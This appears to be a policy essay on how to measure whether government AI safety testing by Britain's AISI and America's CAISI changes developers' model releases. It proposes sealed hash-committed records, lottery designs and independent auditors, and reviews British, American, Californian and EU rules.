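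But a clean test has other explanations. The developer might have done the same work in April without AISI, or AISI's staff might have run out of time before finding a flaw that was still there. Friedrich's rule is a good reason not to dismiss a tester that finds little, but under it an ineffective tester could also take credit for every clean test. Anyone who claims anticipatory influence should therefore say what evidence would count against it.

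One prediction is that developers prepare more for the tests they expect to be hardest. AISI could check this by drawing lots several months before each launch to decide whether the model's biology or cyber safeguards would get a full expert attack. The other set would get only a light automated test. AISI would tell the developer the result, and the developer would save a copy of both sets of safeguards the day before AISI's testing began. After the launch, a separate team would attack the saved copies. If biology safeguards were consistently stronger when biology had been drawn for the full attack, the expectation of a hard test must have improved them, because the copies were saved before AISI reported anything.

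The lottery would need many releases, and a government would be reluctant to let a draw assign a dangerous subject only a light test. It would also miss any preparation developers do equally for both subjects. Still, it could separate anticipatory influence from good work the company would have done anyway, which a clean test alone can't do.

A lapse in testing could provide similar evidence without a lottery. If AISI's findings matter, the first model released without them should have more flaws. If developers prepare more carefully because they expect testing, the effect should appear only in later models, since they may have prepared the first one before learning that AISI would not test it.

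AISI's loss of access in September 2026 was too short to show this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report of the American request and the Telegraph's report of its reversal. The interruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without British testing. Even so, few developers would reorganise their safety work over a gap of several weeks, especially when American officials still wanted to test the models and British access might return at any time.

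### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows what we should expect to see under each explanation. "Unfounded claim" covers cases where the company ignored the testers and cases where it would have made the same changes anyway.

| Evidence | Quiet influence | Anticipatory influence | Unfounded claim | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | "Testing helped" | "Testing helped" | "Testing helped" | All three |
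| Findings | Serious flaws that the company had missed | Few or none | None, or flaws that the company knew about or ignored | Last two, if the test is clean |
| Retest before launch | Reported attacks now fail | Little to retest | Attacks still work, or fail because of a repair the company had planned | Quiet influence and unfounded claim, if the attacks fail |
| Release plan from just before the test | Release departs from it where a finding applies | Release matches it | Release matches it, or departs from it for other reasons | Last two, if the release matches |
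| Ignored advice | Some, but not all | Little advice to ignore | Most of it, unless it repeats the company's plans | Last two, if the testers gave little advice |
| Behaviour when testing lapses | More flaws in the next release | Weaker preparation in later releases | No change | Last two, at first |

A dated list of the flaws the company knew about would help show whether a model passed a retest because of the tester's finding. When a test finds no flaws, documents from the weeks around the launch can't easily show whether the company made changes because it expected the test or the claim of influence is unfounded. To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know what the company does when it expects no test, or at least an easier one.

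### A sealed record

The evidence that would separate quiet influence from an unfounded claim could exist without anyone publishing a jailbreak or a launch date. It would take five steps:

1. Before giving the tester access, the developer writes down its planned launch date, first customers and safeguards. It also lists every flaw it knows about and what it intends to do about each. It then seals the document.
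2. The tester seals each finding on the day it sends it to the developer.
3. The developer logs its response to each finding, including any decision to do nothing, and gives its reason.
4. The tester tries each attack again on the launch version, and both sides log the result.
5. A reviewer with security clearance opens the documents, compares them and publishes counts, including the number of findings on which the developer did not act.

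Sealing a document here means fixing its contents without revealing them, which a cryptographic hash can do. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. It turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing a single letter changes the whole string. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its string, or to find two different files with the same string.

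The developer could therefore publish the string on 1 May and keep the plan to itself. When the reviewer reads the plan in July, she runs it through the same function. If she gets the published string, she knows that nobody has altered even a comma since 1 May. If she had kept the plan in a safe instead, the developer would have had to hand it over before launch, and everyone else would have had to trust that she kept it unchanged.

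If the file contained only a launch date, a competitor could hash every date in the summer and see which hash matched. The developer should prevent this by adding a long random string to any very short file before hashing it. It should also hash each known flaw separately, so that the reviewer can open the entries she needs without seeing the rest.

Here is what the reviewer might find for one invented release. The tester reported nine flaws:

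| | Findings | Fixed before launch | Fixed after launch | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the company's list, repair planned before launch | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| On the list, no repair planned | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not on the list | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had fixed seven of the nine flaws before launch. But it had already planned three of those repairs. If it would have made those three anyway, the findings caused at most four repairs, and fewer if its own staff would have found some of the other four flaws in time. The record would also show that the developer launched with the remaining two reported flaws unfixed.

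The reviewer should probably publish these counts once a year, combined across all developers. If only one company launched a model in a given month, a monthly report of one ignored finding would identify that company and might prompt attackers to look for the flaw.

The record would mostly miss changes a developer made because it expected the test, since a plan sealed just before the test would already include them. A second plan, sealed before the developer agreed to any test, would catch more of these changes. But a company with a standing agreement expects a test of every important model, so even its earliest plan may include them.

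### How the record could fail

A developer that wanted to make the tester look useless could pad its list of known flaws with vague entries. An entry such as "long role-play may weaken refusals" could match dozens of later findings. The reviewer should count a flaw as known only if the developer sealed a working example of the attack. She should also publish how many entries lacked a working example.

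The release plan could make the testers' influence look larger or smaller than it was. A company could flatter the government by sealing a reckless plan and then crediting the testers when it launched more cautiously. It could instead make itself look independent by writing that it would strengthen its safeguards "as needed", so that no change would count as a departure from the plan. It could also seal several plans and open only the most convenient one, unless someone registered a single string for each release. The best check would be to compare the plan with documents that the company needed for other reasons, such as contracts with launch customers and reservations of computing power, which are much more expensive to fake.

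A company's lawyers might object to a dated list of known flaws, because it would be useful to anyone who sued the company after an accident. Staff might therefore stop writing down flaws they didn't plan to fix. The tester would then look better than it was, because some flaws the company already knew about would appear to be new. A promise to use the list only for the review would reduce this problem, but might also protect a company that had been careless.

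The record would also change the testers' incentives. If Parliament judged AISI by how many findings led to repairs, AISI staff could report many trivial flaws that developers would fix without argument. The reviewer would need to grade the findings by seriousness, ideally before learning how the developer had responded.

Even an honest record would take time to become informative. Suppose a developer acts on all ten findings in its first review. If developers ignored 26% of findings, they would still act on all ten about 5% of the time, so the reviewer could not confidently rule out that developers ignore a quarter of findings.

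The hardest part may be finding a reviewer who is independent of both the developer and the government. Private auditors depend on developers for access and future work. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Government staff face pressure too. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that a White House office had become involved and CAISI's officials had been asked to report to it informally. Critics feared that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought it might bring the unit more money and prominence. Either way, an official who reports to the White House would find it hard to say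 that the government's tests had made no difference.

An auditor that answers to the legislature would be a better choice, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States or the National Audit Office in Britain. Both already examine whether government programmes work, and neither would lose its purpose if it found that the testing had no effect. They would need technical experts to judge whether two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw, but they could hire them without letting the developer or the tester choose.

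### Independent assessors under the American order

The reforms proposed in the autumn of 2026 mostly address accountability and access to models, but some would also produce evidence of influence. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding outside assessors to the classified process under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would choose them from the federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run for the government. The candidates, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme that approves cloud services.

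These assessors could catch technical mistakes in the NSA's decisions about which models are covered. They would also create a second record of what the government knew and when. But the proposal is about whether officials judge a model correctly, so it would reveal little about what the developer had planned to release or how it responded.

The centres are also less independent of the government than of the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency. This is supposed to help the centres give objective advice, and it may do so on technical questions such as whether a model can break into a network. But a centre would find it more awkward to report that its sponsor's testing programme had no effect.

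Readers would learn more about influence from a short public summary than from another assessor. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. She adds that the public can't use freedom of information requests to obtain the criteria or results. Officials have a good reason to hide the benchmarks, because an adversary could learn from them which attacks the government can detect. That reason hardly applies to yearly counts of the models tested, the findings that reached developers in time and the findings that led to a change.

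### The British debate over a legal basis

In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of Britain's approach, but noted that AISI already had early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further, calling for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the regulator's proposed powers, including requiring independent checks of safety claims and delaying or prohibiting a release.

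A legal right of access would make it easier to know which models AISI had tested and would stop companies from keeping embarrassing models away from the testers. It might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

If a regulator had the power to delay releases, its formal orders would be much easier to trace than private requests, because each order would have a date, a legal basis and probably a reason. But developers would try to avoid receiving an order, so more of the regulator's influence would come from changes they made in anticipation of one. If five years passed without an order, supporters and critics of the power could still disagree about whether the threat had any effect.

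Two less dramatic recommendations would probably provide more evidence. One would require developers of high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence before release, which would put part of the company's own assessment on record. The other would require a new assessment after any material change in safeguards. If the regulator kept the earlier results, it would have the before-and-after comparison that investigators now lack. It would still need the company's list of known flaws to tell whether government testing or the company's own work led to the change.

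The committee also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew that a company had ignored AISI could then say so without losing her job, which would make it riskier for ministers and executives to claim falsely that testing had influenced a release.

The government has so far promised narrower changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government will amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Such reports come after the event, so they can't show that a test improved a release. They could show that a test failed to improve one if an attacker used a flaw that AISI had reported before launch, but someone would have to compare each incident with AISI's confidential findings to find out.

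### Disclosure rules in California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in 2025, lets large developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes this approach as combining flexibility with independent accountability. Before a release, a developer must report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing its most serious risks, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

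The ban on misleading statements makes false claims riskier for developers, so their accounts of testing should be somewhat more trustworthy than before. But a developer can disclose that AISI or CAISI tested its model without saying what it changed as a result, so the ban is a better reason to believe that testing took place than to believe it had an effect.

California is moving towards compulsory independent testing. In autumn 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws, one on organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and the other on a public register of AI auditors. On 18 November he released recommendations that would go further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters adds that the state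 would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers no longer chose who examined them, which would address the pressure Saurous described.

More private testing would make the government's contribution smaller, because an auditor might find the same flaws, but also easier to measure. Suppose AISI finds ten flaws in a model, a state-assigned auditor finds eight, and four are on both lists. The auditor missed six of AISI's ten, so AISI added at most those six. If the two teams searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, we could also estimate the total number of flaws as 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, of which they had found 14. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total would probably be higher. The calculation requires only the two lists and someone who can compare them confidentially.

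The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each model around its launch, with any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The public may see only a summary.

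The AI Office could therefore have both a tester's findings and the developer's description of its final safeguards, while neither AISI nor CAISI can count on having both. But the developer's report describes the model it has decided to release. If the code also had developers submit their release plan and list of known flaws from before the outside tests, the office could check which safeguards had changed and whether the developer had already planned to change them.
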